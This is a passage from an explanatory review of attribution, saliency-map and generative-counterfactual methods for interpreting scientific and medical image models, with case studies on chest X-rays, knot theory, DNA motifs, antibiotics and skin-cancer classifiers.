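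p = (1 + number of randomised networks that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

If the trained network beats all 20 randomised networks, p is 1/21, or about 0.048. If one of them matches it, p is 2/21, or about 0.095.

This test rules out explanations that would fit any network, but several incompatible ones may remain. Suppose that two internal units, A and B, both copy the input, and the output is on if either unit is on. Removing either unit alone doesn't change the output, so A and B each look like the whole mechanism. But forcing either one on while the input is off turns the output on, which an explanation based only on the other unit can't account for. The paper recommends reporting all the explanations that fit until an experiment distinguishes between them.

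The paper exempts exploratory work, which is meant to generate hypotheses and includes much of what scientists do with heatmaps. A heatmap that only suggests where to look needs no p-value if someone then measures what is there. The test matters when a researcher claims that the heatmap is faithful to the model (confirmation level 1).

### Locating disease on chest X-rays

In medicine, saliency maps can also be tested against radiologists' markings of where the disease is. Arun and colleagues compared eight saliency methods with such markings on two public image collections, one for collapsed lungs (10,675 images) and one for pneumonia (14,863). They scored each map by the area under its precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of highlighted pixels that lie inside the marked region, recall is the share of the region that the map highlights, and a perfect map scores 1.

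| What located the disease | Collapsed lung | Pneumonia |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best saliency method (XRAI, which scores whole regions) | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Worst saliency method (a smoothed form of integrated gradients) | 0.024 | 0.160 |
| The average of all marked regions, whatever the image | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| A network trained to locate the disease | 0.404 | 0.596 |

The comparison with the specialised networks is lopsided, because they were trained on the radiologists' markings and the other networks only on a label for each image. The comparison with the average region is more damaging. That region is the same for every patient and involves no model, yet it located pneumonia better than every saliency method except XRAI. XRAI found disease best of the saliency methods, but it failed the weight-scrambling test on both collections and was among the methods least sensitive to what the network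 had learned.

Two networks with the same design can also produce different maps. Arun and colleagues trained two such networks to detect collapsed lungs and compared their maps with a similarity index on which identical images score 1. Maps made with XRAI scored 0.64, and those made with SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image, scored 0.18. If the two networks rely on different cues, both sets of maps could be faithful. But a scientist who trains only one network could easily mistake what its map shows for a fact about the disease.

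*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2022) compared seven saliency methods with radiologists. Two radiologists marked ten kinds of finding as a reference, and a separate group marked the same images to show how far experts agree. Grad-CAM did best of the seven methods, but its overlap with the reference markings was on average 26.6% worse than the second group's, and its hottest point fell inside the marked region 29.4% less often. It did worst on findings that were small, complex in shape or present in several places. Its overlap was 76.2% worse than the second group's for lung lesions, but 56.1% better for consolidation (lung filled with fluid or other material).

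The model detected support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, with an AUROC of 0.969, but the hottest point of the Grad-CAM heatmap was on the device only 35.7% of the time. Saporta and colleagues say it is difficult to know whether the network relied on something other than the device or Grad-CAM failed to show what the network relied on.

That difficulty affects every study of this kind. A faithful heatmap of the COVID-19 detectors described earlier would highlight the laterality marker, so it would score badly against a radiologist's drawing of the lungs. The average region scores fairly well without reflecting any model's computation. These studies measure whether a model and a saliency method together agree with radiologists, which is useful to know before showing heatmaps to doctors, but they don't measure whether the heatmaps are faithful to the model.

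More recent results on 3D scans are no better. In *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images* (2025), a radiologist rated 150 Grad-CAM maps without knowing which method had produced them. Only 37 highlighted a slice containing the lesion, and none pointed to its core. The paper promotes a rival design and relies on one radiologist's ratings, but a second radiologist would be unlikely to disagree much, given that not one map was rated as pointing to the core.

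### Do heatmaps protect doctors from a bad model?

One argument for heatmaps is that an expert will stop trusting a model if the heatmap highlights the wrong part of an image. Jabbour and colleagues tested this in a 2023 randomised trial. According to The Hospitalist, hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states each read nine written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Of these clinicians, 226 saw a model's predictions with image explanations, and 231 saw the predictions alone.

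The researchers deliberately biased some of the models, and the explanations showed the bias. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* gives the example of a model that used low bone density in patients over 80, which is irrelevant to these diagnoses. Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023) reports that clinicians' accuracy rose by 4.4% when they saw a standard model's predictions with explanations, and fell by 11.3% when they saw a biased model's predictions. Adding explanations did not reduce the harm from the biased model.

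The clinicians in the trial followed the model's predictions even when the explanations showed it relying on the wrong cue, which is a different failure from a misleading heatmap. The trial is good evidence that an expert's acceptance of a heatmap is not a check on the model. The clinicians were completing an online-style exercise rather than auditing a model, and a researcher with more time might do better. DeGrave and colleagues learned from their maps of COVID-19 detectors, but they also tested the models by swapping markers and measuring the result.

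Experts may also like the wrong methods. Arun and colleagues cite a study in which ophthalmologists and optometrists rated Guided Backprop highly. Saliency maps may add little even when the model is good. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review from 2026, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% on their own, 87.7% with a model's predictions, and 88.5% with both predictions and saliency maps. The improvement from adding the maps was not statistically significant.

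### A location without a property

Even a perfectly faithful heatmap would provide an incomplete hypothesis. Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2023) point out in *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* that heatmaps show where the important features are but typically not which of their properties matter, such as texture, shape or size. If a heatmap highlights the heart on a chest X-ray, the network may be responding to an enlarged heart, a blurred edge or a brighter patch of tissue. The viewer has to supply the property, and a cardiologist will naturally supply one that cardiology already recognises. Heatmaps of the retina from networks that predict sex have the same limitation.

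Selvaraju and colleagues found that Grad-CAM could locate a cat in a photograph, but its map was too coarse to show why the network had chosen "tiger cat". They developed Guided Grad-CAM, which brought out the animal's stripes. But the fine detail in that picture comes from Guided Backprop, whose output barely changed when Adebayo and colleagues randomized the network's weights. The stripes may therefore have come from the photograph rather than from anything the network had learned about tiger cats.

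Quite different models can have identical saliency maps, however sharp the maps are. For example, given an image with two pixels, one model might compute their total brightness, x₁ + x₂, and another their contrast, x₁ − x₂. The gradients are (1, 1) and (1, −1). Many heatmaps show only the size of each score and not its sign, so they would look the same for both models.

Keeping the signs helps in that case but not in general. At the point (2, 3), the formulas x₁ × x₂ and 1.5x₁ + x₂ both give 6, and integrated gradients from (0, 0) gives both of them scores of (3, 3). The scores therefore don't show that the effect of each quantity depends on the other in the first formula, while the effects add in the second. Telling the formulas apart requires changing the input. For example, doubling x₁ raises the product to 12 but the sum only to 9.

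## Attribution that led to confirmed findings when each input had a known meaning

A pixel has no fixed meaning because it can fall on a rib in one patient's X-ray and on the heart in another's. Researchers therefore can't meaningfully average its saliency score over patients or turn it into a claim about anatomy. A high score for a named quantity, such as blood pressure or the volume of a shape, suggests that the quantity is related to the outcome, though researchers still have to work out how and test their explanation.

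Attribution scores led to confirmed findings in three cases, two from biology and chemistry and one from mathematics. None involved medical images. The mathematicians used quantities that specialists already studied. DNA letters and the atoms of a molecule also have names, but each means little on its own, so the biologists and chemists had to group them before the scores were useful.

### From a dozen knot measurements to a theorem

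A mathematical knot is a closed loop in space, and an invariant is a quantity that stays the same however you pull the loop around. The space around most knots has a natural curved geometry, called hyperbolic, and its measurements, such as volume, are geometric invariants. Other invariants are algebraic, such as the signature, which is a whole number. In *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI*, Davies, Veličković and colleagues (2021) suspected an undiscovered link between geometric and algebraic invariants.

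They trained a network to predict the signature from about a dozen geometric invariants. On test knots it was right 78% of the time, against a baseline of 25%, and it was never off by more than 2. A knot's signature is always even, so even the wrong answers were the nearest possible ones. They then scored each input xᵢ by averaging the size of a gradient over all N knots in a dataset:

rᵢ = (1/N) × Σ |∂L/∂xᵢ|

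Here L is the network's loss, which measures its error on one knot. The average makes sense only because xᵢ means the same thing for every knot. The researchers had also rescaled the inputs, since the size of a gradient otherwise depends on the input's units.

Three inputs stood out, all describing a tube around the knot. The tube's surface, cut open and laid flat, is a parallelogram. One side, the longitude, runs along the knot and has length λ. The other side, the meridian, runs around the tube and is usually slanted, so describing it takes two numbers, the real and imaginary parts of a complex number μ. A new network given only these three numbers did about as well as the original.

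The scores did not supply a formula. The mathematicians studied the parallelogram and defined a new quantity, the natural slope:

slope(K) = Re(λ/μ) = λ × Re(μ) / |μ|²

The slope measures how far the parallelogram is from being a rectangle. For the stevedore knot, λ is 3.928 and μ is 0.724 + 1.016i, which gives a slope of 1.83, and the signature is 0. For a more complicated knot, 12a52, the slope is −18.6 and the signature is −8. The slope is roughly twice the signature, and a linear model that used only the slope matched the network's 78% accuracy in predicting the signature.

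The first conjecture was that the gap between the two could not be large unless the volume was:

|2σ(K) − slope(K)| < c₁ vol(K) + c₂

The conjecture that the same constants c₁ and c₂ work for every hyperbolic knot is false, although several large datasets supported it. The researchers found counterexamples among about 36,000 knots that they had generated from braids specifically to disprove it.

*The signature and cusp geometry of hyperbolic knots* (Davies, Juhász and colleagues, 2021), the proof paper, explains why the bound fails. Adding q full twists to three strands of a knot that run in the same direction changes the slope by −9q and twice the signature by −8q, up to a bounded error, so the gap between them grows with q. The volume stays below a fixed limit for every q, so no choice of constants lets it bound the gap. Random knots probably contain few long runs of twists like this, which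 would explain why the problem did not show up in the large datasets.

The corrected bound, which they proved, is:

|2σ(K) − slope(K)| ≤ c vol(K) / inj(K)³

The new term, inj(K), is the injectivity radius, which measures how narrow the space around the knot gets outside the tube. Heavy twisting creates a very short loop in that space, so the radius shrinks and the bound loosens. In the examples they computed, c never had to exceed 0.234, and they suggest 0.3 may be enough for all knots. They also proved a version that replaces the radius with a correction to the slope for short loops that link the knot an odd number of times.

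A proof confirms this result at level 4. The people who made the conjecture also proved it, but that matters less than it would for an experiment, because other mathematicians can check the argument. The proof, no part of which came from the network, builds a surface with the knot as its edge and uses an existing theorem to calculate the signature from that surface.

In *Deep Learning and Mathematical Intuition* (2021), the computer scientist Ernest Davis doubts that a network was needed. Davis divides the project into eleven steps and finds machine learning in only two. Ordinary statistics would probably have been enough, Davis argues, because the relationship was simple, only three of about a dozen inputs mattered, and there were nearly three million knots to analyze. Davis also considers a network with 200,000 parameters an odd choice. The proof paper gives this view some support, since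 its early scatter plots already showed a surprisingly strong correlation between the signature and the real part of μ. But Davis's account omits that the injectivity radius, which was used to repair the conjecture, was also among the inputs with the next-highest attribution scores.

If Davis is right, the argument for named inputs gets stronger, because the result would have depended mainly on the choice of invariants, and almost any method of ranking them would have been enough. A case from string theory also supports this argument. Halverson (2026), in *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence*, describes earlier work on about 4 × 10⁷⁵⁵ possible geometries for the hidden dimensions of space. Logistic regression, a simple model with readable weights, led to a proposed rule for when a geometry produces a type of force with a symmetry called E₆. Halverson and colleagues later proved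 the rule. This finding is also level 4, though it is about the geometries and isn't evidence that our universe has one of them. Halverson advises students always to try simple models first, because they often match deep networks on structured mathematical data.

### The same team, without named inputs

The knot paper also reports a second project, in which Davies and colleagues trained a network to predict a polynomial attached to a pair of permutations (reorderings of a list). The input was a graph, a set of up to 362,880 points joined by arrows. Because the points had no labels, a mathematician could learn nothing useful from a high attribution score for one of them.

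To get something usable, the researchers took the highest-scoring 1% of points, collected the arrows between them and sorted those arrows by type, using labels that the network had never received. One type, the extremal reflections, appeared more often than expected, and the reason was not obvious at first. Thinking about why led them to a way of splitting each graph into two parts, and to a proof that the polynomial can be calculated from a particular split. They conjectured that any split of this kind would work. The conjecture held for all of the roughly three million smaller graphs they checked, but they did not prove it.

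Davis considers the network much more important here than in the knot project, because the graphs are enormous and the relationship is complicated. Attribution can work without named inputs if experts can name them afterwards. It took more steps, though, and the sorting worked because mathematicians had already classified the arrows. Radiologists have no comparable classification for arbitrary patches of an X-ray.

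### Grouping DNA letters into motifs

Transcription factors are proteins that help switch genes on and off by attaching to DNA at short patterns called motifs. Biologists know many motifs but much less about how their arrangement affects binding. In *Base-resolution models of transcription factor binding reveal soft motif syntax*, Avsec, Weilert and colleagues (2021) trained a network called BPNet to study this. It takes 1,000 letters (bases) of DNA and predicts where four of these proteins, Oct4, Sox2, Nanog and Klf4, attach in mouse embryonic stem cells.

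On chromosomes held out of training, BPNet predicted the positions of strong binding about as well as a repeat of the experiment did. It predicted the total amount of binding less accurately than a repeat did, with a correlation of 0.62, compared with 0.94 between repeats.

They turned the network into a list of motifs in four steps:

1. Score every base with DeepLIFT, a method that, like integrated gradients, divides the change in output from a baseline among the inputs.
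2. Pick out short stretches that score higher than shuffled DNA would.
3. Align similar stretches and group them, using a program called TF-MoDISco.
4. Average the scores within each group, to show how much each letter contributes at each position.

The choice of baseline is as arbitrary here as it is for images. Avsec and colleagues handled this well by picking the baseline whose scores agreed best with how the model's output changed when they mutated the bases.

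Grouping works for DNA because the same string of letters can recur in thousands of places, and a computer can recognise it exactly. Of the 51 patterns found this way, 18 were unusually long, and most of these came from retrotransposons, sequences that have copied themselves around the genome. Because the copies are nearly identical, counting how often letters occur makes every letter in them look important, whereas the attribution scores highlighted only the short parts that predicted binding. Counting distances between motifs can mislead in the same way. One family of these copied sequences produced 83% of the most common spacings, so a biologist who relied on counts could have mistaken an effect of copying for a rule about gene control.

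The researchers selected 11 representative motifs by hand from the remaining 33 patterns. Around the main Nanog motif, the scores rose and fell every 10.5 ± 0.3 bases. The DNA helix makes a full turn every 10 to 11 bases, so the bases that help Nanog bind lie on the same side of the molecule. Nobody had built this periodicity into the model. Five models trained on different parts of the data gave the same spacing between Nanog motifs, and the measured binding was stronger at the preferred distances.

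Those checks used motif positions from BPNet, so they are not fully independent. *MEPP* (2022) is better evidence. It uses a different method, which relates motif positions to binding strength, and applies it to Nanog measurements from an older type of experiment. Sox2 motifs were enriched around Nanog motifs at intervals of about 10 bases. That puts the periodic spacing at roughly level 3, although both studies used mouse embryonic stem cells.

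### Editing the genome to test the predictions

Avsec and colleagues also used BPNet to simulate experiments. They put one motif into random DNA, predicted how strongly its protein would bind, then added a second motif at various distances and predicted again. According to the model, a Sox2 motif helps Nanog bind nearby, but a Nanog motif does not help Sox2 bind.

They tested this in living mouse stem cells, using the gene-editing tool CRISPR to change two letters of a Sox2 motif in some cells and two letters of a Nanog motif about 120 bases away in others. They grew three separate cell lines for each change. As BPNet had predicted, breaking the Sox2 motif removed Sox2 from the site and also reduced Nanog binding, including at the intact Nanog motif. Breaking the Nanog motif had no noticeable effect on Sox2 but weakened Nanog binding in the surrounding region, which BPNet had also predicted.

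The one-way cooperation between Sox2 and Nanog is therefore at level 4, but only for one stretch of chromosome 10, and only the team that built the model has shown it. The 10.5-base spacing is not at level 4, because the edits did not change the distance between motifs. A direct test would insert five bases between two motifs, which moves one to the opposite side of the helix, and then ten instead, which brings it back. If binding fell with five and recovered with ten, the spacing itself would be responsible.

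Other groups have since used the same procedure widely. *Interpreting regulatory mechanisms of Hippo signaling through a deep learning sequence model* (2025) applied BPNet to a different set of proteins and found motifs that work in combination. *ChromBPNet* (2025) extended the procedure to models that predict how open DNA is to proteins, and found 41 to 60 motifs in each of five human cell lines.

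The later work also shows how a list of motifs can mislead. *Widespread low-affinity motifs enhance chromatin accessibility and regulatory potential in mESCs* (2025) trained models of binding and of chromatin openness on data from mouse stem cells. The binding model found the Nanog motif but the openness model did not, so a motif may be missing only because it has little effect on the outcome being predicted. A motif also doesn't always identify the protein that uses it. *Synergistic and antagonistic activities of IRF8 and FOS enhancer pairs* (2025) notes that related proteins have very similar motifs and that its own assignments still need experimental validation.

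*MORC3 represses a tandem repeat enhancer to regulate interferon* (2026) applies BPNet to a question closer to medicine. It studies MORC3, a protein that helps control interferon, one of the body's signals against viruses. The researchers trained one model on normal monocytes (a type of white blood cell) and another on monocytes without MORC3. They then simulated inserting between 1 and 35 copies of a motif into background DNA. Both models predicted that DNA with a few copies would be open, but only the model of normal cells predicted that it would become less open with many copies. This suggests the specific hypothesis that MORC3 closes down large clusters of the motif, but the simulation alone only takes that hypothesis to level 1.

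### A class of antibiotics

Chemists reason about groups of atoms more than single atoms, so a score for one carbon atom is of little use to them. In *Discovery of a structural class of antibiotics with explainable deep learning*, Wong and colleagues (2024) looked for groups of atoms that were enough to produce a high prediction. According to the 2026 review *Advances in deep learning for antimicrobial research*, they first measured the antibiotic activity of 39,312 compounds and their toxicity to human cells. They then trained graph neural networks, which treat a molecule as atoms joined by bonds, to predict both properties, and applied them to 12,076,365 compounds.

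For promising compounds, a search algorithm removed pieces from the edge of the molecule and ran what was left through the model again. It continued from the cuts that kept the predicted activity high until it reached a small core that still scored well. Like retraining the knot network on three inputs, this directly tests whether one part of the input is enough for the model. However, a fragment may look quite unlike the complete molecules the model was trained on, so its score could be unreliable.

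Compounds with the same core formed a candidate class. The team discarded compounds too similar to known antibiotics or containing chemical groups known to cause problems in drugs, and tested 283 in the laboratory. Active compounds were more common in the candidate classes. One class worked against methicillin-resistant *Staphylococcus aureus* (MRSA), a bacterium that resists many standard antibiotics. In mice with MRSA infections of the skin or thigh, it reduced the number of bacteria about tenfold.

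The claim that this class kills MRSA is at level 4, because the same team gave a compound to infected mice, which is an intervention. Testing whether the core makes the compounds work requires a different experiment, in which chemists alter the core and leave the rest of the molecule unchanged. The model could not show how the compounds kill bacteria, but separate laboratory experiments suggested that they disrupt the difference in acidity across the bacterial membrane.

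The study showed that the search led to active compounds more often than chance would, which is useful even if the cores imperfectly describe how the model makes its predictions. The review overstates this result when it concludes that the study proved machine-learning models for drug discovery can be interpretable.

More recent work from the same laboratory designs new molecules instead of explaining predictions about existing ones. *A generative deep learning approach to de novo antibiotic design* (Krishnan et al., 2025) reports two lead compounds that reduced infection in mouse models of gonorrhoea and MRSA skin infection. Structurally similar compounds also killed bacteria. This is further evidence that models can find antibiotics, but it doesn't replicate the 2024 class.

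### Clear hypotheses can still be wrong

Named inputs make a hypothesis clear, but it can still be false. Asthma was a named input in the pneumonia network described earlier, and its score was misleading. Inputs in medical records also tend to be correlated. If two blood tests rise and fall together, a model can use either one, and their scores may change when someone retrains it.

Tests were also unusually easy to run in the successful cases. Mathematicians can compute another 36,000 knots, and biologists can change two letters of DNA, but researchers can't give people asthma to test a prediction. Easy testing may therefore explain part of the success that seems to come from having inputs with known meanings. The graph project helps somewhat to separate these explanations, because its data were just as easy to generate but its attribution scores were much harder to use. However, it is only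 one comparison, and its mathematics was also harder.

Named inputs also limit what researchers can discover from a model. Attribution on the knot network could only identify invariants that someone had already defined and put in the table. The natural slope was not in the table, and people had to invent it. Images are harder to interpret, but they can contain properties that nobody has thought to measure.

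## Generative counterfactuals: showing what change moves the prediction

Unlike a heatmap, a generative counterfactual can show which property of an image affects the prediction. If enlarging the heart on a chest X-ray raises the predicted chance of disease, the model responds to heart size, or to something that changed along with it.

### The objective

*Counterfactual Contrastive Analysis* (2026) describes the goal as finding the smallest realistic change to an image that would alter the prediction. In general form, researchers look for the altered image x′ that minimises

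ℓ(f(x′), t) + λ d(x, x′) + μ u(x′)

Here x is the original image, f is the classifier and t is the target prediction, such as "diseased". The term ℓ is large when the prediction for x′ is far from t. The weights λ and μ set how much closeness and realism count.

The distance d keeps x′ close to the original. The simplest version adds up the differences between pixels. This can be misleading because moving an image sideways by one pixel changes many pixel values but almost nothing a person would notice. A common alternative, LPIPS, compares a trained network's representations of the two images, which matches human judgements of similarity better.

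The last term, u, penalises images that don't look real. Without it, the optimal change is often too small to see. Suppose a classifier adds up 10,000 pixels, each with a weight of 0.01 or −0.01, and pixel values run from 0 to 1. Shifting every pixel by 0.02 in the direction of its weight raises the total by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 2. If the total is the log-odds of disease, this invisible shift can move the prediction from 27% to 73%. Such a change is an adversarial attack. *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) distinguishes counterfactuals from adversarial attacks by requiring a counterfactual to make changes that people can understand.

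In practice, most researchers train a generator on real images and search only among the images it can produce, instead of writing down u as a formula. Researchers have also morphed heartbeats on an electrocardiogram this way.

### How StylEx works

StylEx, the system that Lang and colleagues used, is based on StyleGAN2, an image generator. StyleGAN2 is a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator learns to make images while a second network, the discriminator, learns to tell them from real ones. Its images depend on thousands of numbers called style coordinates, many of which control a single visible property. StylEx works as follows:

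1. Train a classifier on the medical task and freeze it.
2. Use an encoder network to compress a real image into a list of numbers, and add the classifier's prediction to the list.
3. Turn the list into style coordinates, from which the generator draws an image.
4. Train the encoder and generator together until the result looks real, resembles the original and gets the same prediction.
5. Change one style coordinate at a time and record how the prediction moves.

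Training minimises the sum of three losses, which Lang and colleagues weighted as follows:

L = L_adv + 0.1 L_rec + 0.1 L_cls

The adversarial loss L_adv is the standard GAN loss, which rewards images that the discriminator classifies as real. The reconstruction loss L_rec measures how far the generated image is from the original, pixel by pixel and by LPIPS.

The classifier loss L_cls ties the generator to the model under study. It is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the classifier's predictions for the original and the copy, which is zero when they agree. If the classifier gives the original a 90% chance of disease and the copy 60%, the loss is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.4), or about 0.23. A generator trained without this loss might smooth away a tiny spot because it hardly affects the image's appearance. If the classifier relies on that spot, L_cls penalises the generator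 for losing it.

The trained generator had 5,952 style coordinates. The researchers discarded the first 2,048, which tended to produce coarse and unrealistic changes, and tested the rest on 1,000 images. They raised and lowered each coordinate by four standard deviations and counted the images whose prediction moved by more than 0.15. A coordinate passed if it moved the prediction that much in roughly 10% of the images in both classes, or 20% in one class. The researchers adjusted these percentages by hand for each classifier, aiming for about ten coordinates.

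A second filter removed coordinates that pushed the prediction the same way, toward "normal" or toward "abnormal", whether they were raised or lowered. The two changes should have opposite effects. When they have the same effect, the edited images have probably stopped looking like real X-rays, and the classifier's output on them is unreliable.

Four standard deviations is a large change, so a coordinate can rank highly even if it varies too little among real patients to explain much of the model's accuracy.

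### Other ways to generate the change

An earlier approach, whole-image translation, trains a network to turn images of one class into images of the other. It changes every relevant property at once. If diseased eyes have both wider veins and a slightly different colour, the translated image has both, and a viewer may notice only the more striking one. StylEx can show them separately if its generator has learned separate coordinates for them.

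Many newer methods use diffusion models, which generate an image by removing noise in small steps. In *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues (2022) used the classifier to push the image towards the target class during this process. They penalised distance from the original image and started late in the process, so that much of the original survived. A second classifier, trained to resist adversarial attacks, helped steer the process away from meaningless changes, so the resulting images may partly reflect what that classifier responds to.

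A classifier that guides diffusion has to work on noisy, partly generated images. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026) cites this as a reason that existing methods are fragile, and instead builds a classifier into the diffusion model, using named concepts that users can switch on and off. This is convenient for a new system but doesn't explain an existing classifier. *Counterfactual Contrastive Analysis* generates its edits without a classifier, so its images may show how two groups of patients differ, but they are not evidence of what a particular model uses.

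*From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion* (Luu, Le and colleagues, 2025) does not use the second classifier. It uses a visual explanation method to choose the region to edit, then combines an adversarial attack with a diffusion model to change that region realistically. If the explanation method picks the wrong region, the counterfactual will be wrong too, so this approach could have the same problems as saliency maps.

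### Eight medical predictions

Lang and colleagues applied StylEx to eight classifiers, using photographs of the front of the eye, photographs of the retina, and chest X-rays. A panel of doctors, engineers and social scientists then discussed what the image changes showed and why they might help the classifier. HbA1c is a blood test that reflects average blood sugar over recent months, and low haemoglobin means anaemia.

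| Prediction | AUROC | Attributes reviewed | What the panel saw |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cataract (front of eye) | 0.87 | 2 of 4 | Spokes in the lens and a dimmer red reflection, both known signs |
| Low haemoglobin (front of eye) | 0.79 | 2 of 5 | Fainter vessels in the conjunctiva, the membrane over the white of the eye (known sign); thicker eyeliner (confounder) |
| High HbA1c (front of eye) | 0.70 | 2 of 3 | Paler eyelid margin (candidate sign); thinner pale ring at the edge of the cornea (probably patient selection) |
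| Smoking (retina) | 0.71 | 1 of 3 | Wider veins (known sign) |
| High blood pressure (retina) | 0.78 | 1 of 4 | Narrower arteries (known sign) |
| Sex (retina) | 0.94 | 1 of 6 | A difference in the vessels behind the retina (unexplained) |
| Abnormal chest X-ray | 0.97 | 3 of 8 | Enlarged left side of the heart and wider centre of the chest (known signs); exposure (likely confounder) |
| Black race (chest X-ray) | 0.96 | 3 of 9 | More conspicuous bones (cause unclear); collarbone position and upper lung volume (likely confounders) |

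Seven of the 15 attributes were known signs, which is good evidence that StylEx can find real medical features without being told what to look for. The proportion is less informative, because 42 attributes passed the automatic filter and one expert in each field chose which ones the panel would discuss. The criteria included whether a change looked physiologically plausible, which favours signs that doctors already know. This way of saving time is a poor fit for a method meant to discover unknown signs, and some of the 27 other attributes may have been more interesting.

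The stated target for the classifiers was an AUROC of roughly 0.8 or more, to ensure a strong signal to explain. Four of the eight scored below that, and the HbA1c classifier was the weakest.

Most of the classifiers also predicted age and sex, so the researchers could check for confounders by seeing whether an attribute changed those predictions too. Thicker eyeliner raised the predicted chances that the patient had low haemoglobin and that the patient was female. Women have low haemoglobin more often than men, and in this dataset they presumably wore more eyeliner. For X-ray exposure, the panel suspected that the classifier was partly detecting bedside X-rays, which are taken of sicker patients and vary more in quality.

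The ring around the cornea, which becomes more common with age, shows how easily experts can explain a result. Before learning which way the effect went, the medical experts suggested that older patients would have worse control of their diabetes, so a thicker ring should go with higher HbA1c. The classifier had instead learned to associate a thicker ring with lower HbA1c. The panel then proposed that the screening programme referred its sickest patients elsewhere, so the older patients who remained were relatively healthy. The researchers checked this explanation against plots of HbA1c and eye disease by age, so it has some evidence behind it. But the first explanation had also sounded reasonable, and the experts would probably have kept it if the effect had gone the other way.

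When the classifier predicted race from chest X-rays, higher collarbones lowered the predicted chance that a patient was Black. The panel had expected the opposite, because collarbones appear higher in bedside images and Black patients are in hospital more often. However, in this Boston dataset, bedside views made up 69% of Black patients' images and 75% of other patients' images, which fits what the classifier had learned. But a model that used only the view would have an AUROC of about 0.5 + (0.75 − 0.69)/2 = 0.53, so the view explains very little of the classifier's 0.96.

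### Has anyone tested the eyelid sign?

Lang and colleagues presented the pale eyelid margin as a possible new signal of high HbA1c. The panel suggested it might reflect damage to the meibomian glands, which line the eyelids and produce the oily part of tears. No published study appears to have measured eyelid pallor and compared it with HbA1c.

Some evidence supports the panel's explanation, though part of it is older than the StylEx result. The Endocrine Society's *Loss of gland in eyelids may be a biomarker* (2020) describes a small study in which people with higher HbA1c had lost more of their eyelid glands. HCPLive's *Dry eye loss of tear glands could indicate increased HbA1c levels* reports that 35 of 37 diabetic patients with HbA1c above 6.6% had lost at least 40% of their glands, compared with 12 of 23 patients below 6.5%. *Association of the glucose metabolism continuum (fasting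 plasma glucose/HbA1c) with tear-film stability* (April 2026) found that, under one definition of dry eye disease, the odds of having it rose by 27% for each extra percentage point of HbA1c.

Neither study looked at pallor. Even if high blood sugar damages the glands, the damage may not make the eyelid margin pale enough to show in a photograph. As the panel noted, makeup could also explain the paler margin. People put eyeliner on or near the eyelid margin, so a paler margin could mean less eyeliner. The haemoglobin classifier responded to eyeliner in photographs from the same programme.

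The eyelid sign is therefore at confirmation level 1 at best. Reaching level 2 would take fairly little work. Researchers could measure the brightness of the eyelid margin in photographs not used in training, leave out patients wearing makeup, and test whether brightness predicts HbA1c among patients of the same age and sex. All the patients in the original dataset had diabetes, so this would test the sign as a marker of poorly controlled diabetes, not of diabetes itself.

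### Dermatologists describe what changed

The researchers who had audited the COVID-19 detectors later worked with dermatologists to examine skin-cancer classifiers. *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, a May 2023 preprint by DeGrave, Cai and colleagues, examines five classifiers that separate melanoma from harmless lookalikes. Two came from smartphone apps, two from academic research, and one was a smaller version of a competition winner. The journal version, *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI*, appeared in December 2023.

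For each image, a generator produced a "benign" and a "malignant" version that the classifier placed on opposite sides of its decision threshold. The researchers trained ten generators, one for each classifier on each of two image collections. One collection had 20,260 images taken through a dermatoscope, a magnifying instrument for skin, and the other 889 ordinary clinical photographs. Two dermatologists independently described in their own words how the versions differed. They saw the pairs in random order, without knowing which classifier each pair came from, and together examined thousands of counterfactuals.

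For every classifier, in both collections, the most common difference was how dark the lesion was. A darker lesion usually raised the predicted chance of melanoma, as it would for a dermatologist. The exception was the ModelDerm classifier on dermatoscope images, which it had never been trained on. Some classifiers also used irregular pigment networks or a bluish-white veil over the lesion, both of which dermatologists look for.

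The classifiers also responded to the surrounding skin, including its hair, brown spots, texture and pinkness. Several of these features had opposite effects in different classifiers. A pinker image shifted the prediction toward benign in DeepDerm, a reproduction of a well-known academic model, and toward malignant in Scanoma, one of the apps.

To check the pinkness result without a generator, DeGrave and colleagues shifted the colour of all 20,260 dermatoscope images by a fixed formula and reran the classifiers. The predictions moved in the directions the counterfactuals had suggested, with an average drop of up to 0.17 for DeepDerm. This is strong evidence at level 1, because the researchers changed only the colour and knew exactly how. They could not do the same for most other attributes, because no standard tool can, for example, add an irregular pigment network to a lesion without changing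 anything else.

The audit also compared the classifiers' and dermatologists' judgments of which image in each pair looked more like melanoma. Scanoma agreed best with the dermatologists, but other classifiers predicted melanoma more accurately. Agreement with experts is therefore a poor guide to accuracy, even when they judge images made to reveal what the classifier uses. All five classifiers performed unsatisfactorily on a separate set of 282 clinical images with more varied skin tones, so the audit is much better evidence about the classifiers than about melanoma.

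### How generators mislead

A generator can make changes that have no effect on the classifier. DeGrave and colleagues found this problem in the method they adapted, whose discriminator compared each generated image with real images that had received the target prediction. This rewarded the generator for copying anything typical of those images, whether or not it affected the classifier. They changed the discriminator to compare generated images with all real images. Comparing the generated benign and malignant versions of an image also helps, because a flaw that the generator adds to every image will appear in both. Researchers can test any difference that still looks suspicious by undoing it alone and checking whether the prediction changes.

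Properties that are correlated in the training images may also change together in the counterfactuals. In the skin audit, the malignant versions often had darker surrounding skin. The classifiers could be responding to skin tone, lighting or both, and the images alone can't show which. The sign of this problem is that experts can describe the same change in two ways. Separating the properties requires an edit that alters only one of them, as the colour shift did, or real photographs of the same skin under different lights.

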